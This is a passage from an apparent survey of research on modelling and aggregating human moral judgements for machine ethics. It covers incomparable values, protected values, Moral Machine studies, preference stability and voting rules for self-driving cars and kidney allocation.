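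This argument looks like the puzzle in which a heap of sand remains a heap whenever one grain is removed, so a single grain must be a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) makes this objection, arguing that "is comparable with" is vague. The objection weakens the case for parity but does not affect the small-improvement argument.

A modeller who only wants to predict choices does not need to resolve most of this dispute. Whether the options are on a par, incomparable or vaguely related, a small improvement to one may not determine which is chosen, and a single precise score per option cannot represent that.

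### A range of weights

One way to represent unranked options is to replace each exact weight with a range. Suppose two options have values (4, 1) and (1, 4) on two moral dimensions. The weight on the first dimension, w, can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight on the second is 1 − w. One option counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range.

| Option | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
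|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| (4.5, 1) | 2.4 | 2.75 | 3.1 |
| (1, 4) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The options (4, 1) and (1, 4) are unranked because each scores higher at some weights. The option (4.5, 1) is better than (4, 1) because it scores higher at every weight, but it is still unranked against (1, 4) because it scores lower when the first value's weight is 0.4. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Raising the first value above 5.5 would make the improved option better than (1, 4), because it would then score higher at every weight in the range.

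In the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one option is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it, and the two are on a par if rationality permits either preference. Each weight in the range can then stand for one permissible way of judging.

Leaving pairs of options unranked causes problems when a machine has to act. A program that ranks kidney patients could pass an unranked pair to a committee, but a self-driving car cannot defer its choice, because staying on course is itself one of the options. Amartya Sen's answer is that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. Over several decisions, however, a program that follows this rule can end up with a worse option than it started with. It may swap (4.5, 1) for (1, 4), and then (1, 4) for (4, 1). The rule allows each swap, but (4, 1) is worse than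 (4.5, 1) at every weight. Broome suggests that choosing (1, 4) over (4.5, 1) also commits the chooser to choosing (1, 4) over anything worse than (4.5, 1). A program could follow this advice only if it kept a record of the options it had turned down.

Risk creates a further problem, which Caspar Hare discovered. Suppose that a coin toss decides the result of two plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Average |
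|---|---|---|---|
| X | (4.5, 1) | (1, 4.5) | (2.75, 2.75) |
| Y | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |

The results of the two plans are unranked whichever way the coin lands, but plan X has the better average result at every weight. The program's answer depends on whether it averages the results before comparing the plans, and the range of weights does not determine whether it should.

### Regret after the right choice

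Regret is separate evidence for plural values, because it can arise even when one option is clearly better. Michael Stocker, like Williams, makes this argument. On this view, an exciting job in a distant city may be worth taking, but a person who takes it can still regret leaving friends behind, because the excitement does not replace them.

Hurka's monist reply was that a person can regret that someone else went without. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The children matter to her in the same way, yet something irreplaceable is lost whichever she chooses. This also suggests that loss does not require different values. Regret is therefore only modest evidence for pluralism and no evidence that the options are incomparable.

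A total leaves out what is lost on each dimension. In the example above, (4, 3) beats (1, 4) at every weight in the range, but choosing it still gives up one unit on the second dimension. A model can keep this information by reporting the loss on each dimension next to the verdict.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no benefit could justify cutting down an ancient forest. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) studies values like this, which people resist trading for others, particularly economic ones. It proposes that protected values express absolute rules about actions, regardless of the consequences. People who hold such a value about forests tend to say, for example, that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing, and that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

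*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies. In the first two, trade-offs that put a price on a sacred value provoked moral outrage and "cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm the value.

In a weighted sum, an absolute refusal would need an infinite weight. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) point out that a single respondent with an infinite value would make the group's average infinite, whatever everyone else thought. Two respondents with opposing infinite values would make any decision impossible. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

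Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see how absolute the refusals are. In one, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as dumping a factory's waste in a river, and called 57 per cent of them unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students found one for about half of these refusals, but changed their answer for only 10 per cent of all the refusals. Counterexamples had more effect in a later experiment, where some participants tried to think of them for only half of the actions. The share they called unacceptable whatever the benefits fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those actions and hardly changed for the others.

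People also had less trouble with conflicts between protected values than the absolute language suggests. Fifty-two people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes. Even when they protected both programmes, they called neither cut immoral in 66 per cent of cases. They said that such choices can always be avoided in 23 per cent of these cases, compared with 12 per cent for unprotected programmes, which looks like wishful thinking.

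Small risks posed the strongest challenge to absolute refusal. Forty-nine people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat with various benefits and possible harms, such as the extinction of a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
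| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |

An infinite weight would make every figure in the last column 0 per cent, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. People might treat tiny chances as zero, so Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm in another experiment, and approval fell as the amount rose. Their conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" is a little too dismissive. People still refused in 57 per cent of protected cases when the chance of harm was one in ten million, which a large but finite weight would not easily explain.

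Other work also suggests that the refusals depend on how researchers ask. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways, and only one reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values care less about quantity. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that switching between positive and negative wording did not affect people with strong protected values, though it swayed others. This suggests that some refusals are more stable than ordinary preferences.

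### Priority orderings and multi-objective planning

A *priority ordering* represents a refusal to trade one value for another, and needs no infinite numbers to do so. The program compares options on the most important value first and uses the next value only to break a tie, so no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) combines priorities with *multi-objective planning*, which keeps a separate score for each objective. The objectives come from moral theories, and two theories may share a priority. The program first finds the *undominated* plans, those for which no other plan is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It then chooses among them.

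In their test case, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. He can wait at home, or he can take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission, which puts her at risk. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's. If the theory that counts Hal's welfare has priority, or the two rank equally, the program selects stealing. If the theory that counts Carla's welfare has priority, the program selects waiting, because that ordering rules out any risk to her, however small.

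Waiting instead of stealing lowers Hal's expected utility by 1.28 and raises Carla's by 1.10. A weighted sum would therefore favour stealing if Hal's weight were above about 0.46, and allowing his weight to range from 0.4 to 0.6 would leave the two plans unranked. The priority ordering ranks them, but only by ignoring one person's welfare whenever the other's is at stake.

When theories rank equally, the program looks for the plan that people would be least likely to regret. An outcome counts against a plan if, according to some theory, another plan could have turned out better and was expected to. The program adds up the probabilities of these outcomes, counting an outcome more than once if there are several objections to it, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

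In a simplified version with two one-hour steps, if Hal waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in the first hour and, if he survives, the same chance in the second. His overall risk is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If he steals, he and Carla each have a 25 per cent chance of dying. One theory counts deaths, and an equally ranked theory forbids stealing. Waiting gets a total of 0.84, because the outcomes in which Hal dies count against it. Stealing gets 1.0, because every outcome involves a theft. Waiting has the lower total, so it is chosen, although it leads to more expected deaths. In the longer version used for the experiments, stealing was still chosen after Kolker and colleagues added the rule against theft.

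The final step therefore brings back a single scale. The scores stay separate until the program chooses a plan, and then an outcome with a theft counts the same against a plan as an outcome with a death. Someone still has to decide whether the two should count equally.

Separate scores also take more computation. The test case had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the program solved each version in under 60 milliseconds. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. There would be little time to use it in an emergency on the road.

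### What a 50 per cent prediction can mean

A model with one score per option can represent all these difficulties only as a probability near one half. That probability may mean inner conflict, an evenly split population or indifference. Slow answers, repeated questions and small improvements to one option help to tell the three apart, as the table shows for people who answer carefully.

| Source of the 50 per cent | The same person answers again | One option improves slightly |
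|---|---|---|
| Indifference | May change answer | Nearly everyone chooses it |
| Inner conflict | May change answer | Choices stay about even |
| Evenly split population | Gives the same answer | Choices stay about even |

Neither test is enough by itself, because each gives the same result for two of the three cases. Careless answers also make the pattern harder to detect. With a weight of 0.5, improving (4, 1) to (4.5, 1) raises its score by 0.25, and the logistic function predicts that 56 per cent of choices will favour the improved option over (1, 4). A researcher would need several hundred answers to tell this reliably from an even split.

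## How to find considerations that a model has left out

A model can predict its data well and still lack something that people weigh, if nothing in the data depends on it. Before anyone combines different people's judgements, a consideration can go missing in three places:

- the feature list, if no feature or combination of features stands for it
- the cases shown, if it is absent from them or varies too little to matter
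- the answers allowed, if respondents have no way to express it

### Comparing a simple model with a neural network

Modellers often look for missing features by studying a model's *residuals*, the gaps between its predictions and people's answers. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose studying the gaps between the model's predictions and those of a more accurate neural network instead. "Regret" refers to errors that the model could have avoided. The method works as follows:

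1. Fit a simple model with weights that a person can read.
2. Train a neural network on the same inputs, with enough data for it to predict better than the simple model.
3. List the cases where the two predictions differ most.
4. Look for something these cases have in common, and add it to the simple model as a feature.
5. Repeat until the two models predict about equally well.

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model is a weighted sum with 22 weights: 20 for the types of character, one for having to swerve and one for the crossing signal. The network receives 42 numbers that completely describe a dilemma: the counts of each type of character on the left and on the right, the car's lane, and the signal. It has more than 3,000 parameters, so it can combine these numbers in very complicated ways.

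*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier version of the study, gives an example of a disagreement between the network and the simple model. A car must either hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally or swerve and kill a cat crossing legally. 78 per cent of people saved the woman, and the network predicted 80 per cent. The simple model predicted only 41 per cent, because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. It made the same error in similar dilemmas, so the researchers added a feature for choices between humans and animals.

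Another group of disagreements involved choices between old and young people. This contrast and the earlier one were among the six built into the Moral Machine site's dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the model. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors versus other people, and then combinations of the contrasts with the signal and the car's lane.

| Model | Accuracy |
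|---|---|
| Rules only (against swerving and against saving people who cross illegally) | 63.0% |
| Counting lives, with a value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three (the final model) | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

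Agrawal and colleagues tested every model except the last on dilemmas they had left out of training. The gain from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent is an average over all dilemmas, so it can understate the improvement on particular ones. The starting model was wrong by about 40 percentage points on some dilemmas.

The last row is an upper bound rather than a usable model. It predicts that everyone will give the most common answer to each dilemma. People disagree, so even this is wrong about one time in five. The bound is too high, because it is calculated from the same answers that it has to predict. If only one person judged a dilemma, for example, the prediction is always right. The 3.6-point gap between the final model and the upper bound is therefore weak evidence that the model is missing anything.

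A person has to find the pattern in step 4, which seems worth the effort. Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two and three inputs, and ended with 181. The resulting model was 75.8 per cent accurate, which is worse than their own model after a single round. They estimate that an automatic search would need combinations of at least twenty inputs to match their method, because a contrast such as humans against animals depends on many characters at once.

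The paper's description of the final model as "entirely interpretable" is generous, because the model has more than 200 weights, many of them for overlapping features. For example, a dog's weight is 0.333 and a large man's is only 0.165, although people usually save humans over animals. A separate feature for humans against animals now accounts for much of that preference, so neither character's weight means much by itself.

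### Why the raw answers are a worse guide

It may seem odd to check a model against another model when people's real answers are available. The trouble is that the answers contain noise. Call the share of people who would save one side, if everyone in the population answered, the true share. On average,

(data − model)² = (truth − model)² + noise.

If 100 people judge a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, the recorded share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the largest chance error will be around 20 points. A modeller who starts with the largest gaps between model and data will therefore spend much of the time trying to explain chance errors, and collecting more dilemmas increases the size of the largest ones.

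The network's prediction for one dilemma draws on answers to many similar ones, so chance errors partly cancel out. If its remaining errors are unrelated to the simple model's, the network is a better guide than the data once its average squared error is smaller than the noise. With 100 answers per dilemma, the noise is about 0.05² = 0.0025, so a network that is typically off by 3 percentage points, with a squared error of 0.0009, would be good enough. Nobody knows the true shares, so Agrawal and colleagues treat the dataset as large enough, as a rule of thumb, when the network predicts better than the simple model. In the earlier version of the study, this took roughly 100,000 decisions.

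The largest gap between their starting model and the data shows what can go wrong. Respondents had to choose whether a car heading for four people should instead kill a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents let the people die, compared with between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent in 44 similar dilemmas. The starting model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Because these predictions are close, the method gives this dilemma low priority.

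Agrawal and colleagues attribute the strange result to noise, but chance cannot explain it. If the true share were 17 per cent, the share among 649 independent answers would typically be within 1.5 percentage points of that. A fault in the records is more likely, such as one visitor or program submitting the same answer hundreds of times. The network is useful here too, because one corrupted dilemma has little influence on its predictions.

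### Testing the new features on new people

Searching through residuals can turn up patterns that exist in only one dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered predictions for three of their findings and tested them with 2,086 people recruited online.

The model's feature for preferring humans to animals had made it worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals, which suggested that people did not give criminals the usual priority over animals. In a later experiment, new respondents chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the car's lane and the signal, and the other men 79 to 91 per cent of the time. Agrawal and colleagues call this dehumanisation, and argue that the low weight for criminals in their model already accounts for any wish to punish.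 "Dehumanisation" is a strong word when most respondents still saved the criminal, although only 37 to 56 per cent did in the original Moral Machine data.

Another experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In a weighted sum, adding the same adult to both sides does not change the difference between them, because the adult's value cancels out. But when the car was heading for the younger side, Moral Machine visitors saved a girl crossing illegally over an old woman 66 per cent of the time, and saved the girl's side only 53 per cent of the time when a woman was added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who do not know better, but not adults.

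Their new data support this less clearly than they say. They found a significant difference between the two versions of the dilemma in three of the four comparisons where they expected one. But their results table lists the higher rates under the version with the extra adult, the reverse of the original pattern. Either the column headings are wrong or the effect changed direction, and their statistical tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

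In the remaining experiment, people chose between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a woman, people saved her about as often as the average for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a man, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally, and only 14 per cent saved him, compared with an average of 25 per cent for legal and illegal crossing. All eight predictions for this experiment held. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people interpret an unclear situation in favour of whoever they already want to save, but they did not ask respondents what they had assumed.

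### What the comparison cannot find

The simple model and the network receive the same 42 inputs, so comparing them can reveal combinations of recorded features that the simple model leaves out, but not features that nobody recorded. For example, most people might excuse pedestrians who cross on red to catch a lost toddler. If the data record only the red light, neither model can account for the toddler, and comparing their predictions won't reveal the omission.

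Equal accuracy therefore means that the simple model uses its inputs about as well as the network does, but the list of features may still be insufficient, so that cases with the same features sometimes draw different judgements. The follow-up experiments could not test for this either, because Agrawal and colleagues made the new dilemmas with the Moral Machine site's own design tool.

Both models also pool everyone's answers, so they give no weight to a fact that half the respondents count in someone's favour and the other half count equally against them. Comparing the models separately for each person would solve this, but a network needs far more answers than one person is likely to give.

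### Asking people what matters

Asking people is a more direct way to find considerations that a model has left out. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. They asked which facts about a patient should count before suggesting others. Participants then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasons. Six features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity and years on the waiting list.

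Some participants cared about distinctions that these features leave out, such as whether a patient's obesity had a genetic cause, whether someone with an addiction had sought treatment, or whether the dependents were young. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, partly because they lacked information that might have changed their minds.

A single feature also stood for several considerations. Participants took a long wait to mean that the patient needed a kidney urgently, had suffered on dialysis for years, or deserved to go first out of fairness. Two people who give waiting time the same weight for different reasons will agree until those reasons support different decisions, as with a patient who has waited ten years but is in stable health.

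Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear versions of a feature. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Four counted waiting time only when it was between five and ten years. (The interviewers had told them that patients live for five to ten years on dialysis on average, which probably suggested the threshold.)

These thresholds show how the choice of cases can hide a consideration even when it is on the feature list. If every patient in a survey had waited less than five years, the four participants would seem not to care about waiting, and a model would give it no weight. If no patient had more than one dependent, the answers could not show whether a second one matters. More realistic cases may help, such as the traffic simulations used in *Goodness behind a wheel*. The paper also describes a "hybrid" approach in which researchers combine ordinary people's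 intuitions with expert judgement to decide which factors matter.

An interview study of twenty people is too small to show how common a consideration is, and the reasons people give may not be the ones that determine their choices. Many participants said that adding up weighted features matched their own approach best, although they could not give exact weights. Cousins and colleagues also found that weighted sums predict kidney choices well. The thresholds may therefore matter more for explaining such choices than for predicting them.

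### Answers that people could not give

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose who would die, so anyone who thought that a car should ignore gender had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program a car, one attribute at a time. About half could choose only which group to save, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

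These results are consistent with each other. If supporters of equal treatment had no preference between men and women, they would have split about evenly when they had to choose. Most of them probably think a car should ignore gender, but would save the woman if they had to pick someone. A model with one weight for gender cannot represent both views.

In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions would depend on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk and whether it would have to swerve. The second car's would also depend on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9 per cent chose the first car.

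Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the wording favoured equality. The options for saving one group mentioned killing the other, but the equal option did not mention killing. It could just as well have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups.

Bigman and Gray had already given 843 other Americans a version that mentioned killing. Support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower on half of the questions, so the wording matters. But 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8 per cent fitness and 84.7 per cent status. The main change was on obeying the law, where 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who were crossing legally.

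Awad and colleagues also point out that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true, but Bigman and Gray's result for gender suggests that people who want a rule of equal treatment often don't follow it when they have to choose.

The reply also contains unpublished Moral Machine data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness, status, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or obeying the law. According to Awad and colleagues, only status showed a clear gap between what people chose in the dilemmas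 and what they said they wanted.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. In both datasets, equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status. The datasets differ most on age, where about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality, while slider responses favoured the young. This difference may be partly due to the wording and to the sliders' starting positions, which already reflected forced choices. More forced-choice data would not settle the matter.

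### People who change their answers

An omitted consideration can also make a person's choices look inconsistent. If a description does not give the ages of a patient's dependents, someone may imagine toddlers one day and teenagers the next, and choose differently. Keswani and colleagues suggest this as one source of the inconsistency in their interviews. But people also choose inconsistently because they change their minds, get tired or feel torn. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

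To measure how often people change their answers, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. People departed from their own usual answer about 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a choice, and 10 to 14 per cent of the time when the choice was controversial. Five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer.

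People do not always give the same answer to the same choice, which limits how accurate any model can be. If they give their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, a model that receives only the descriptions of the patients can predict at most 86 per cent of their answers, however good its features are.

In the larger study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste does not seem to be why their answers changed. For one choice, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones. Changes were also more common when a weighted sum gave the two patients similar totals. Inner conflict would explain both findings, but indifference easily explains only the second.

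Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible choices, while models of different people agreed on about 74 per cent. The difference is surprisingly small, but some of the disagreement within a person arises because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed only 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

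Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) found similar results in a larger study, which followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the choice, 6 to 20 per cent of answers changed. When people's answers changed, the models fitted to them often changed too. A neural network fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both.

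Some people's fitted models relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A modeller would want to keep a considered change of mind and discard the effects of fatigue, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

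### Tests for a careful modeller

No single test covers all three places where a consideration can go missing.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with a neural network that has the same inputs | Missing combinations of recorded features | Features that nobody recorded |
| Ask open questions before showing a list | Considerations the modeller had not thought of | How common they are, or how much they affect choices |
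| Add one new fact to otherwise identical cases | Whether that fact changes judgements in those cases | The effect of facts that nobody thought to add |
| Try the model on real cases | That the features or the original cases were too narrow | Which consideration is missing |
| Allow answers such as "treat them equally" or "I need to know more" | Views that a forced choice hides | What people would choose if they had to |
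| Ask the same question again on another day | How much error comes from changing answers | Whether a change is noise or a considered revision |

The tests are more informative together. Suppose a hospital models each kidney committee member's choices with a weighted sum of ten features from real patients' files. These models predict 75 per cent of new choices, and more flexible models with the same features predict 78 per cent. Members who read the same file again repeat their usual choice 90 per cent of the time.

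The 3-point gap between the two kinds of model suggests that the less flexible kind leaves out combinations of features. The members' own inconsistency accounts for the 10 per cent that no model could predict. The remaining 12 points could mean that the flexible models need more examples or that the files contain something the ten features do not record. If doubling the number of examples doesn't help, the hospital should ask the members what they noticed in the files where the models went wrong. It can then add each detail they mention to some files, leave the rest of each file unchanged, and check whether the members' choices change.

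## Combining many people's judgements into one

A hospital with a separate model for each committee member still needs a single ranking of its patients. To get one, it needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns many people's judgements or weights into one result. Some rules merge people's weights once, before any case comes up. Others apply each person's model to the case at hand and count the resulting verdicts. These two approaches can lead to different decisions, and the choice of rule affects how often a minority gets its way.

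### Four steps from comparisons to a decision

Noothigattu and colleagues merge weights. Their system for self-driving cars has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine data made about 14 each. The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers.
2. Learn each person's weights. Person i's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum, wᵢ·x, as in Kim and colleagues' model, but the noise follows a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over z is therefore Φ(wᵢ·x − wᵢ·z), where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.
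3. Summarise. The program averages the weights of all N people: w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N.
4. Aggregate. Faced with a set of options, the car takes the one with the highest w̄·x.

Because each utility is a weighted sum, w̄·x is also the average of everyone's utility for x. The car therefore picks the option with the highest average utility. The third step makes the decision faster, since a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models.

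The second step is the weakest, because 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with ten features and five options per case, 30 comparisons per voter found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons found it 92.4 per cent of the time. With 20 features, 30 comparisons found it only 74.6 per cent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out in the average, but averaging removes only random errors, not errors that many people share. They also point to Kim and colleagues' method, which supplements each person's answers with information from other respondents.

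To test the third step, they compared the system's choices with the results of a *Borda count*. In a Borda count with ten options, each voter's ranking gives nine points to the first option, eight to the second and so on down to zero, and the option with the most points wins. With two options, this is a majority vote. The researchers used the fitted models as voters and sampled rankings from them. In 3,000 test cases, the system's choice using the averaged weights matched the Borda winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

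These figures show that replacing the modelled voters with one average loses little, but they do not measure whether the system agrees with society. Both sides of the comparison rely on the same fitted weights, so wrong weights or a missing feature can cause the same error in both. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people themselves would have chosen.

### Why the voting rules agree

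Voting rules often disagree. In an example from Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, rewritten here for 11 people, the voters rank three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Option A beats both B and C by six votes to five, so a rule based on head-to-head contests picks A. The Borda count picks B, with 14 points to A's 12 and C's 7. B also has the most first-place votes.

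Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears when a single model represents all voters. In this summary model, each option has a fixed score, and voters' rankings differ only because of random noise. If A has a higher score than B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped, because noise is at least as likely to leave A ahead as to put B ahead. A voting rule must therefore make the highest-scoring option a winner if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up. Most familiar rules, including the Borda count, meet these conditions. Fioravanti and colleagues extend the result to more voting rules and other kinds of noise.

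With this theorem, the designer doesn't have to choose a voting rule, but only because the summary step has already removed the disagreement. In the summary model, everyone has the same weights and people differ only by chance. The model could never produce the table above, where three people rank the options B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, while four rank them A, B, C and only two rank them B, A, C. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with several models instead of one, which would keep some of the disagreement, but they note that their theorem would then no longer apply.

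### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some conflict between voting rules is unavoidable. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, list the three conditions in his theorem:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

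With three or more options, no rule can meet all three conditions and also turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.

The Borda count fails the second condition. If C drops out of the example above, A beats B by six points to five, although C was never going to win. Head-to-head majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

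Averaging utilities gives each option a single number, so the group's preferences cannot form a circle, and C's score does not affect the comparison between A and B. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers rules that use only rankings. An average also uses the size of each person's preferences, so it assumes that a utility of 3 means the same for everyone.

Averaging utilities assumes that they are comparable between people, which is doubtful here. Suppose that one person's utility for swerving is 3 higher than for staying, while for each of two other people it is 1 lower. The average difference is (3 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33, so the car swerves even though two of the three want it to stay. This might be fair if the first person cared three times as much. But people who answer more consistently also get larger weights, so the first person may just have answered more carefully.

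### What averaging does to a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) remove this advantage by giving every set of weights the same overall size. They then study how averaging treats a minority, using a model with two groups in which everyone within a group has the same weights.

They treat each group's weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between the two arrows. At 0 degrees the groups have identical priorities, at 90 degrees their priorities are unrelated, and at 180 degrees they are exact opposites. If options are equally likely to differ in any direction, the groups disagree about a share of pairs equal to the angle divided by 180. The minority's share of these disputes is

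(angle between the average and the majority's weights) / (angle between the two groups' weights).

Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about saving pedestrians rather than passengers, and 30 per cent care only about saving the young. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart, and the average is (0.7, 0.3). In a dispute, one option is better for pedestrians and the other is better for the young. Under the average weights, the minority wins only if its option's lead on youth is more than 2.33 times (0.7 / 0.3) the other option's lead on pedestrians. The average lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's weights, so the minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes (23.2 / 90).

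Now suppose that the minority also prefers to save passengers, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5). The angle between the two groups' weights is 150 degrees, and the average is about (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's weights. The minority wins 18.8 / 150, or about 13 per cent, of disputes. Most of its influence goes into reducing the average weight on pedestrians from 0.7 to 0.44, which has little effect because only the ratio between the averaged weights matters, and the minority now adds less weight to youth as well.

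| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30 per cent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority therefore wins a smaller share of its disagreements with the majority when they cover more issues. The exact percentages would not carry over to a real system, because real populations do not divide into two uniform groups and real cases do not differ equally in every direction. But the mechanism would carry over, because opposing weights cancel out in any average.

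### Reporting weights strategically

The examples so far assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can do better by exaggerating. In the 90-degree example, the majority can pretend to oppose saving the young by reporting weights of about (0.90, −0.43). The average with the minority's (0, 1) is then about (0.63, 0), so youth no longer counts and the majority wins every dispute.

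The minority can exaggerate too, but it has fewer people. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' reports are stable, meaning that neither group could gain by changing its own. For a 30 per cent minority, stable reports exist when the angle is below about 155 degrees, but not when it is larger.

This assumes that people know how large the groups are and can report weights directly. Visitors to the Moral Machine only clicked on pictures and could hardly have calculated such a reply. But if a website's results were going to be used to program real cars, people would have a reason to try, and some might play many times. Fioravanti and colleagues leave both misreporting and repeat voting to future work.

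### Medians, lotteries and another average

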